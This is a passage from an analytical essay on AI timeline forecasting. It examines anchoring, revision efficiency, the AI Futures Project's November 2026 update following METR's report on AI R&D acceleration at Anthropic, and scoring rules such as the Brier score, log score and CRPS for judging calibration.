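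Expertise gives little protection against anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 chose about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 chose about eight.

AI forecasters probably anchor too. But we can't infer how much from these experiments, because a benchmark trend or a survey date does carry information, and a forecaster should move towards it.

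### How to tell anchoring from justified trust

The cleanest test is to randomize which cue forecasters see first. Researchers could show half of a group METR's time-horizon trend and the other half a survey date, collect forecasts for the same milestone, then show each half the other cue and ask again. The first forecasts ought to differ between the halves because they are based on different evidence. By the second round everyone has seen the same evidence, so any remaining difference must come from the order. Researchers can run this test without knowing when the milestone will arrive.

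Another test compares the weight a forecaster gives a cue with how well that cue predicts. Suppose two cues each suggest a date, with typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂ years, and their errors have correlation r. If neither cue is biased, the weight on the first that makes the combined error smallest is:

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

If one cue is typically off by two years and another by four, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the first is 16/20, or 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 12/12, or 100%. The weaker cue adds nothing in that case because it repeats the better cue's errors and adds others of its own. The main cues for AI timelines overlap so much that a forecaster could in principle be right to use only one.

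Researchers can estimate error sizes for short-range questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but not yet for HLMI.

William Nordhaus, an economist, proposed a test that needs only a series of forecasts for the same event, in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should change a forecast only when something unexpected happens, so nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the last one. If rₖ is the size of revision number k, an analyst can estimate:

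rₖ = a + b·rₖ₋₁ + error

For an efficient forecaster, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, revisions tend to continue in the same direction. For example, new evidence might justify moving a forecast ten years earlier, but the forecaster moves it four years now, three at the next update and three at the one after. If b is negative, the forecaster tends to overreact and then partly reverse the change. Nordhaus found that economic forecasters tended to take in news too slowly.

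The rule strictly applies to the probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date. But median dates drift later as time passes without an arrival, even if there is no other news, so a run of revisions towards earlier dates is slightly more surprising than the same run towards later ones.

### Twenty years away

An experiment can show that a number caused a forecast to move. A pattern in existing forecasts is weaker evidence because it usually has several explanations, and an inference about what a forecaster was thinking is weaker still.

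AI Impacts assigned its two question wordings at random, and the difference in wording moved the HLMI date by 17 years. This is strong evidence that the form of a question changes people's answers, but neither that survey nor any of the studies below randomly varied which AI cue human forecasters saw.

The oldest evidence comes from public predictions. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950 and found 95 that gave a date. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts, non-experts and people whose predictions had already failed all gave a similar range of dates. If people kept saying "about twenty years" while computers and algorithms changed enormously, they were probably not basing the number on the evidence.

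If waits were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 5 and 100 years, about 17% would fall between 15 and 25 years, which is about half the observed 35%. If the 95 predictions were independent, sampling error would give a range of roughly 25% to 45% around the observed share, which excludes 17%. But they were not independent, since some people made several predictions and many had read each other's work.

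A bigger problem is that some predictions are more likely to be published than others. Someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to write about the date, and magazines have little reason to print it. A date about twenty years off is near enough to interest readers and far enough away that few will remember to check it. Published predictions could therefore cluster around twenty years even if each forecaster had weighed the evidence properly, so anchoring is one of several explanations for the observed cluster.

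More systematic surveys do not show a fixed wait. Over the four AI Impacts rounds, the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, so the respondents were not all repeating the same number, though other things may have influenced them.

### Survey dates that keep moving earlier

The HLMI date moved three times over those four rounds, each time to an earlier year. On Nordhaus's test, a run like this could mean that researchers were taking in the news too slowly. They may have stayed too close to their old dates in 2022 and again in 2023.

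Three revisions are far too few to establish this. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. AI Impacts also draws a new sample of researchers each time, whereas the test is about people revising their own forecasts. The other date from the same surveys, for FAOL, moved in both directions. It was about 120 years away in the 2016 round, or around 2136, then moved later to 2164 in the 2022 round and earlier again over the next two rounds.

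Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved earlier, and they treat this agreement as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. They report that some forecasts based on Metaculus definitions of AGI fell from 50 years to five. A change that large makes slow updating more plausible, since a forecaster who had read the earlier evidence correctly would rarely need to move so far. But a series of real surprises that all pointed the same way would also produce it. Because the methods overlap, they can't count as several separate confirmations of either explanation.

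Monthly panels such as LEAP suit the test much better. Analysts could check whether last month's change in each panellist's probability for one fixed date predicts this month's change.

### The stale revenue figure

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast several AI indicators a year ahead in a survey by AI Digest. One question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the current figure, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI says forecasters may have anchored on the outdated figure.

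Its own calculation suggests that this was not the main cause. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the total gives $19.2 billion, which is $11.2 billion short of the outcome.

This may slightly understate the baseline's effect. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times $4.7 billion, so the median respondent's implied growth rate was slightly above the range that people described. Applying the same multiple to the corrected baseline gives about $21.8 billion. On these two calculations, the old figure accounts for 22% to 40% of the dollar shortfall. Most of the shortfall came from growth, which was about 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

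Even the part that comes from the baseline is weak evidence of anchoring. A respondent who believed the survey's figure and multiplied it by a sensible growth rate reasoned correctly from wrong data. Anchoring would mean staying close to $4.7 billion despite having good reason to move further from it, and we can't tell from the survey whether anyone did that.

A question about SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, comes closer to a natural experiment. The survey first listed the best score as 55%. Several weeks after the launch, AI Digest replaced this with 71.7%, the score of OpenAI's new o3 model. Epoch AI found that some people who expected slow progress seemed to have reasoned from the lower number. But respondents were not randomly assigned to see one number or the other, and those who answered later had also had more time to hear about o3. Despite the low starting number, the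 median forecast for the whole group was 88%, above the eventual score of 80.9%.

### Choosing parameters to fit a date

Critics of timeline models instead charge that modellers pick parameters to reproduce a date they already believed. Those modellers would be anchoring on their own earlier forecasts. The AI Futures Project admits this is possible, and there is some reason to suspect it, because Lifland and Jurkovic reached matching 2025 dates from very different time horizons.

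That charge is an inference from the results. Two people can have honest reasons for choosing different values for one parameter and offsetting values for another. The AI Futures Project's revisions also count against the simplest version of the charge. In December 2025 it released a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Modellers who only wanted to confirm *AI 2027* would be unlikely to have published it. But they may have changed their minds before building the model, in which case the model would still reflect their intuitions.

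Having one group choose the parameters and another run the model would be a better safeguard than trying not to look at the output. Researchers could also give several groups of modellers different provisional dates, chosen at random, and see whether each group picks parameters that move the forecast towards the date it was given.

Naam complains that the evidence lacks variety. Many of the best-known charts and forecasts of AI progress, including *AI 2027*, use METR's time-horizon data. If Naam is right that real work inside AI companies looks very different, all of these forecasts share the error. This can happen without any psychological bias, because the field has few good measurements. But sharing data makes anchoring harder to notice, since a forecaster who checks a date against other forecasts will often be checking it against the same data.

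### Dates predicted by language models

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of test because researchers can control exactly what information a model receives. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, gave six models questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions required a model to name the month in which an advance would become public.

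For advances that came after their training data ended, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average. The mean error ranged from 4.9 months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to 35.9 months for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-5.4, one of the newer models, was 9.5 months late on average. In one case, it predicted November 2029 for a pharmacological result that appeared in December 2025.

The way the researchers chose the questions would make predictions somewhat late even if forecasters were not too cautious. Every advance on the list had happened by March 2026. A good forecaster, asked in 2023 about a hundred possible advances, would expect some to take ten years, and those slow ones are missing from the list. The forecaster's average prediction for the remaining advances would tend to be too late, even if the average for all hundred was right.

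LLaMA 3.3's scores bear more directly on anchoring. It did worst of the six at picking which technical approach would succeed, with 43% correct against 79% for GPT-5.4, but best on dates, with 94% of its predictions within two years of the truth. Its average prediction was July 2025, and a system that gave that answer to every question would have been within two years of every event on the list. LLaMA's good score on dates could therefore come from staying near a default date. The averages can't establish this, so the next step is to check whether the predicted dates cluster regardless of the question.

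Wu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on a random subset of 500 advances, comparing each model's unaided answers with its answers after a web search restricted to material from before the model's cutoff. For advances that predated the cutoff, the search helped most with predicting dates and judging feasibility. The models had evidently not been making full use of the relevant evidence, as one would expect of a forecaster attached to a default. But the search added a lot of evidence at once, so the result does not show how much weight the models put on any one cue. A bias in language models also would not establish that people share it.

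### One report and a three-year jump

The most dramatic case of a single cue moving a forecast came in November 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project had written that its timelines had shortened only slightly and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly an AI so useful that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. According to Zvi, Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030. Kokotajlo's had been the end of 2028.

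They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote that many things had influenced them, but that the biggest single influence was a report METR had published five days earlier.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looking at test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use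 of AI.

Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is about what one gets by taking 80% of the extra speed. That speed-up had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's August model.

### Filtering the model

Despite the size of this surprise, the authors kept the model's parameter distributions and filtered its output. Each run gives a complete path, including how much AI is speeding up progress in each month and when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. The authors kept the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 and discarded the rest. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August runs would have reached that speed-up.

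The median arrival date among the remaining runs was February 2027. The date is so early partly because these runs tend to share other features. In the typical run, AI was already about as good as the median human researcher at choosing which experiments to do ("research taste") by September 2026.

Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, made the forecasts later. Most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months implies, so the added condition removed the most explosive paths.

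Filtering is a legitimate way to update a model, but it treats METR's estimate as exact. METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With an estimate this uncertain, a forecaster should keep all the runs and weight each one by how likely METR's estimate would be if that run were true. Runs with a speed-up of 1.4 would then get less weight than runs at 1.7.

The difference can be large. Applying the 80% share to METR's range gives a range for AI's contribution of about 1.24 to 2.6. Suppose this is a 95% interval with normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 1.7 is then about 5.5 times as likely if the true figure is 1.7 as it is if the true figure is 1.2. Multiplying a forecaster's earlier odds by 5.5 gives the new odds, if these are the only two possibilities:

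| Chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up before the report | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 4% | 19% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 30% | 70% |

This leaves out the uncertainty in the 80% share, which would make the report weaker evidence. It also leaves out all evidence from other sources, which could make the case stronger. Even so, someone who fully believed the August model should have thought a 1.7-fold speed-up unlikely after reading METR's report. Filtering effectively sets the last column to 100%.

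Keeping only the runs in the tail of a model that has just failed poses a further problem. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, those runs may match the new figure for the wrong reasons, and their predictions for 2027 would deserve little trust. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

### Evidence for a slower pace

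*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Google DeepMind assessed its own progress a few weeks before the METR report and found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human correction. The assessment relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and an internal index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

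This result does not clearly contradict METR's finding. A rise from 0.091 to 0.118 is an acceleration of about 30%, which is the bottom of METR's range, and it may have failed to reach significance because there are only a few months of data. Google also attributed the high score of its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more investment and computing power, whereas METR had ruled out compute as the explanation at Anthropic. Around the same time, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said publicly that the company was starting on the path to AI that improves itself.

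METR's estimates also vary more than "twice as fast" suggests. Its main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

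### Anchoring or strong news?

The case for anchoring is that forecasters moved their dates by up to three years largely because of one estimate, about one company, that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. It also warned that growth in the comparison period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. A forecaster who filters a model to match the central estimate stays very close to that one number.

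Relying on whichever of several companies has the largest speed-up is also risky. Extreme measurements are usually due partly to luck, so the highest of several estimates is more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic may also have gained some of its speed by catching up with its competitors, as Naam suggested.

However, the report did contain new information, because METR had seen results for three internal models stronger than anything Anthropic had released. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered whether a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough had caused the acceleration. It thought these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming its own view.

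Forecasters also have a good reason to give the fastest company extra weight, because the milestone arrives when the first company reaches it. If Anthropic is accelerating and Google is not, the arrival date depends mainly on Anthropic. Google's figures are evidence about whether METR's measurement is right, but they don't cancel it the way an opposite measurement of the same company would.

The forecasters did not rely on the filtered model alone either. They listed several simpler extrapolations:

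| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growing gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Without METR's figure of a twofold acceleration, the automation data and the employees' estimates still give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028, much earlier than Lifland's previous median and a little earlier than Kokotajlo's. The case for an earlier date therefore does not depend entirely on METR's estimate, but it does depend on evidence from Anthropic, some of it poor. In informal Slack polls, employees put their own speed-up at about 12-fold in October, which METR regarded as very weak evidence because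 people had answered with little thought. Individual speed-ups also do not translate directly into a speed-up for the whole company.

Zvi argues nearly the reverse, that forecasters were already anchored before November. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the METR report, and one of about 1.7 for a later Haiku model. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate only to 1.9. On this view, anyone who changed their forecast a lot in November had failed to make smaller changes in the weeks before.

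The AI Futures Project has a partial excuse, since both figures seem to have come out after its August forecast and it had planned only quarterly updates. A forecaster who publishes four times a year will make larger jumps than one who publishes every week, even if both respond correctly to the news. But the project had made one error earlier. In December 2025 it lengthened its timelines largely because it expected less of a speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated, and METR then found a large early speed-up.

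Kokotajlo's published medians are the longest series on which to try Nordhaus's test:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Later |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Earlier |
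| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Earlier |

The first two medians come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the period when AI rapidly improves itself. The milestones vary, but the direction of each change is clear. After the first change, three of the next four went in the same direction as the change before. If the direction were random, at least three of four would match 31% of the time, so the series gives hardly any evidence of slow updating. Kokotajlo has also moved his median in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting attachment to any one date.

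In November, the evidence justified moving forecasts to earlier dates. A forecaster who moved from 2030 to 2029 or 2028 would have been responding to real information about unreleased models, supported by weaker evidence from other sources. Forecasting a likely arrival in 2027 requires either more trust in METR's central estimate than METR itself expressed, or a belief that the August model was already badly wrong before the report appeared. Zvi, who accepts most of the same evidence, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

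Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a similarly strong conclusion from the report without having seen the redacted parts. Forecasters outside Anthropic and METR can't improve much on this until somebody makes a comparable measurement at another company. Their next few revisions should tend to move back towards later dates if they overreacted in November, or continue towards earlier ones if they were too slow before the report and still are.

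## How can calibration be tested before the forecast event has happened?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that puts HLMI in 2042. But a forecast that assigns probabilities to a range of dates also gives one for the next year or two, and each year without HLMI is some evidence about whether that probability was right. Forecasters can also answer many smaller questions that resolve sooner. Analysts score both with a few standard tools.

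### Calibration curves and the Brier score

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst groups a forecaster's resolved questions by stated probability and plots how often the events in each group happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If only 60 of 100 events given an 80% chance happened, that group's point lies below the diagonal, and the forecaster was overconfident.

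The Brier score measures accuracy with one number. If f is the stated probability and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is:

(f − x)²

Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average over N questions splits into two parts:

calibration = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

refinement = (1/N) × Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

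Here nₖ is the number of questions given probability fₖ, and oₖ is the share of those questions for which the event happened. Refinement is close to zero when a forecaster sorts questions into groups in which the event nearly always or nearly never happens.

Suppose half of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 80% for 50 of them, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the rest, of which 10 happen. Both have a perfect calibration score of 0, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.16. The first forecaster is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely, like one who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning.

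Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found the same pattern in real forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also forecast border changes and secessions. These are the averages over all three periods:

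| Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Others, on nuclear questions | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| Border specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.094 |
| Others, on border questions | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

All four groups were almost perfectly calibrated, so a calibration curve would barely distinguish them. The nuclear specialists did better because they could tell which countries were likely to build a bomb. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions resolved positively. Someone who gave every country a 12% chance would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.105, about twice the specialists' 0.05 for that period.

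### Scores that reward honesty

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking scores don't meet this definition. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a training course for weather forecasters, gives the example of scoring people by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecaster who says 40% has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while one who says 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.40. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference, saying 40% has the lower expected penalty, 0.24 compared with 0.40 for saying 0%.

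The log loss that Adamczewski recommends for judging fitted curves is also strictly proper. When used to score forecasts, it is usually called the logarithmic score, and it equals −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. It differs most from the Brier score for confident mistakes. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% instead of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.98 instead of 0.81, but a log score of 4.6 instead of 2.3. Someone who gave it 0% gets an infinite log score. Tetlock and colleagues prefer the log score where the worst error is to dismiss a catastrophe, and the same reasoning applies to a forecaster who gives almost no chance to advanced AI arriving early.

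Prizes can remove the incentive to forecast honestly that a proper score creates. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a prediction contest on the 64 matches of a football World Cup in which players went all-in towards the end. If only the top places win prizes, a player who has fallen behind gains nothing from honest forecasts and may as well gamble.

### Intervals and whole distributions

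For a forecast of a number or a date, the simplest check is interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked language models for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer and found that the models were systematically overconfident. Coverage has the same weakness as calibration, because a forecaster could get exactly 90% by giving an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

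The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes in the whole distribution. For a forecast F and a true date y, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives it as:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. The integral adds up the squared gap between the forecast curve and this step, so it is the Brier score for "has it arrived by x?", summed over every date x. The result is in years, and for someone who names a single date it is just the number of years by which they missed. These are the scores of three invented forecasts:

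| Forecast | Arrival at the start of 2031 | Arrival at the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 2029 to 2033 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Spread evenly from 2027 to 2047 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Certain of 2035 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The sharp forecast does best if it is right and very badly if it is wrong. The wide forecast beats the confident guess of 2035 in both cases.

In a timeline forecast, F may level off at 90% because the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive. If the milestone does arrive, the squared gap never reaches zero afterward and the integral is infinite. Scorers can avoid this by agreeing in advance on an end date, such as 2100, and ignoring everything after it.

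### Scoring a forecast while the milestone is still ahead

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and B gives it 60%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence favours A by 2 to 1, because A gave that outcome an 80% chance and B gave it 40%. If it has arrived, the evidence favours B by 3 to 1.

We can do the same with the August 2026 forecasts for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland a little over 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence will favour Lifland's forecast by almost 5 to 1. If it has, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's by less than 2 to 1, before accounting for the exact date.

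With no arrival by today's date T, the log score is −ln(1 − F(T)), and the part of the CRPS up to today is ∫F(x)² dx. At the start of 2031, the 2029–2033 forecast in the table would have a CRPS penalty of 0.17 years. By the start of 2034, its penalty would be 2.3 years, compared with 0.3 years for the 2027–2047 forecast. A forecast that is too early therefore scores badly long before the milestone arrives, while one that is too late can't score badly until then.

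One such result is weak evidence. Someone who thought A and B equally credible would put 67% on A after a 2-to-1 result in A's favor. Someone who had trusted B four times as much as A would still trust B twice as much. The result can also easily be misleading, because even if B's 60% is exactly right, there is a 40% chance that the milestone doesn't come and A looks better.

Tetlock and colleagues show how much forecasters' scores can depend on one event. Their nuclear specialists gave lower chances of nuclear war than the other forecasters, and scored better on the 10- and 25-year questions because no war happened (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better). If a nuclear war had happened in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). Nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war, so the specialists may have been well informed or lucky.

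Their remedy is for rival camps to agree beforehand how far each possible result would move them.

### Many questions with early answers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports an exercise to set research priorities, in which experts put the validation of partly unresolved forecasts among the most important topics. As a substitute, Sarma and colleagues recommend holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and tracking each forecaster's accuracy. Forecasters might predict the best score on a benchmark next December or a company's revenue in a year.

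A tournament needs a lot of questions. Suppose a forecaster says 80% and we want to know whether such events really happen 80% of the time or only 70%. With n independent questions and a true rate of p, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the ten-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05. Taking p as 0.75, midway between the two rates:

n = 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 75

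Even then, if the true rate is 70%, the test will detect the problem only a little more than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 140 questions. The forecaster must have answered 80% to all of them, so checking a whole calibration curve takes several hundred questions.

Comparing two forecasters is hard too. *Who has the best probabilities?* shows that if their probabilities typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, a gap of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, is unlikely to be luck. But if one forecaster has every probability right and the other is always off by 0.1, the expected gap is only 0.1², or 0.01. It could take 400 questions for that gap to equal two standard deviations.

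These figures assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions are correlated. If a new training method works unexpectedly well, scores on dozens of benchmarks will beat the forecasts at once. By the formula for correlated sources, 100 questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as only about 9 independent ones, and an unlimited number would count as 10. Questions can match 75 independent ones only if the correlation is below about 0.013.

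A good tournament should run for several years and cover outcomes such as revenue, chip supply and adoption as well as test scores. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, treats its questions as statistically independent and acknowledges that this may overstate its confidence. The assumption is easier to defend there than in a tournament about AI alone, because the questions come from many unrelated fields.

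Comparing forecasters on the same questions, as *ForecastBench* does, removes some of the noise, because a hard question is hard for everyone. It doesn't remove errors that are shared across questions. If one forecaster always expects faster progress than another, a single year of surprisingly fast progress can make that forecaster look better on nearly every question.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

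Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee calibration on distant, vague ones, so a forecaster who is good at predicting next year's benchmarks may still be bad at predicting HLMI. Testing this properly would mean collecting long-range forecasts now and waiting at least ten years for the results, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out.

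The forecasts from 1988 and 1997 are valuable because they can already be checked against outcomes. Accuracy fell on both nuclear and border questions as forecasters looked further ahead, but error grew 2.5 times as fast on border questions. Nuclear specialists were more accurate than non-specialists at both five and 25 years, while border specialists had no advantage at short or long range. This pattern is consistent with short-range skill carrying over to longer-range forecasts within a subject.

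The evidence is thin, though. Only 15 of the 47 people who answered the nuclear questions counted as specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the positive outcomes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The periods also overlap, so Pakistan's 1998 tests counted as a success for the 1997 forecasts at all three ranges, which makes some carry-over between ranges automatic. AI also moves faster than the subjects Tetlock and colleagues studied, which they deliberately chose because they were slow-moving and gave long-range forecasters a fair chance.

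Data from Tetlock and colleagues also show how forecasters who are calibrated at short range can go wrong further out. If the risk is the same in every period, a 20% chance of an event within five years implies a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance within ten years and a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance within 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave lower probabilities for the later dates than this formula implies. The researchers suggest that these people may have anchored on their first answer. For AI milestones, the yearly chance should rise as AI improves, which is a reason to give higher probabilities than the formula does.

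The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a more direct test for AI forecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters therefore don't share a long-range view that others could adopt. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, but this can't be checked yet because nobody knows who is right about 2100.

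*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), offers a possible reason. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If two camps expect the same benchmark scores next year, no short-range tournament can distinguish between them, so organisers need to look for questions on which the camps already disagree. When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, they will show whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.

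Carry-over matters less for the earliest AI dates, because a 24-month question asked today covers the period up to December 2028, including the years in which Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. It matters a great deal for forecasts of 2042 or 2098.

### Checks that need no outcome

Forecasts that contradict each other cannot all be right, and an analyst can find contradictions immediately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) check three rules in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must the probabilities of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. The third rule is that an event can't be more likely than another event it implies. This means the chance of HLMI by 2040 can't be lower than the chance of HLMI by 2035, or higher than the chance of an Automated Coder by 2040.

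Passing such checks is not evidence of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to repair forecasts from a system built on GPT-5.1. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by less than 3%. Asking a language model to fix the forecasts, without further training, also removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a model to use the reasoning behind each forecast, removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9%.

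Another approach is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* considers for questions that won't resolve for decades. It rewards people for accurately predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. This gives them a reason to think carefully about distant questions, but if every group makes the same mistake, those who share it score best.

### Testing a combination against its parts

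The tests described so far apply to any forecaster. To test whether combining cues helps, researchers would have to score the combination and each single cue on the same past questions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did much of this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some methods predicted the score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers or a summary of results on several benchmarks.

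The researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models, on a scale where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
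| Chatbot rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Few of the 38 models were the best of their time, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. Each method also starts from a single input, and the study did not test an average of the compute and date forecasts.

A test of combined forecasts could extend this design. At half-yearly dates from 2023 on, researchers would make one forecast from benchmark trends, one from compute trends, one from surveys and one from all three, for questions resolving six to 24 months later. They would set the combination's weights using only questions that had already resolved by the forecast date. They should also include simple baselines, because a combination that can't beat them isn't worth using. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a similar rolling test on forecasts of how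 well fixed models would do on newer material. Repeating the latest yearly score gave an average error about a third lower than averaging all past scores.

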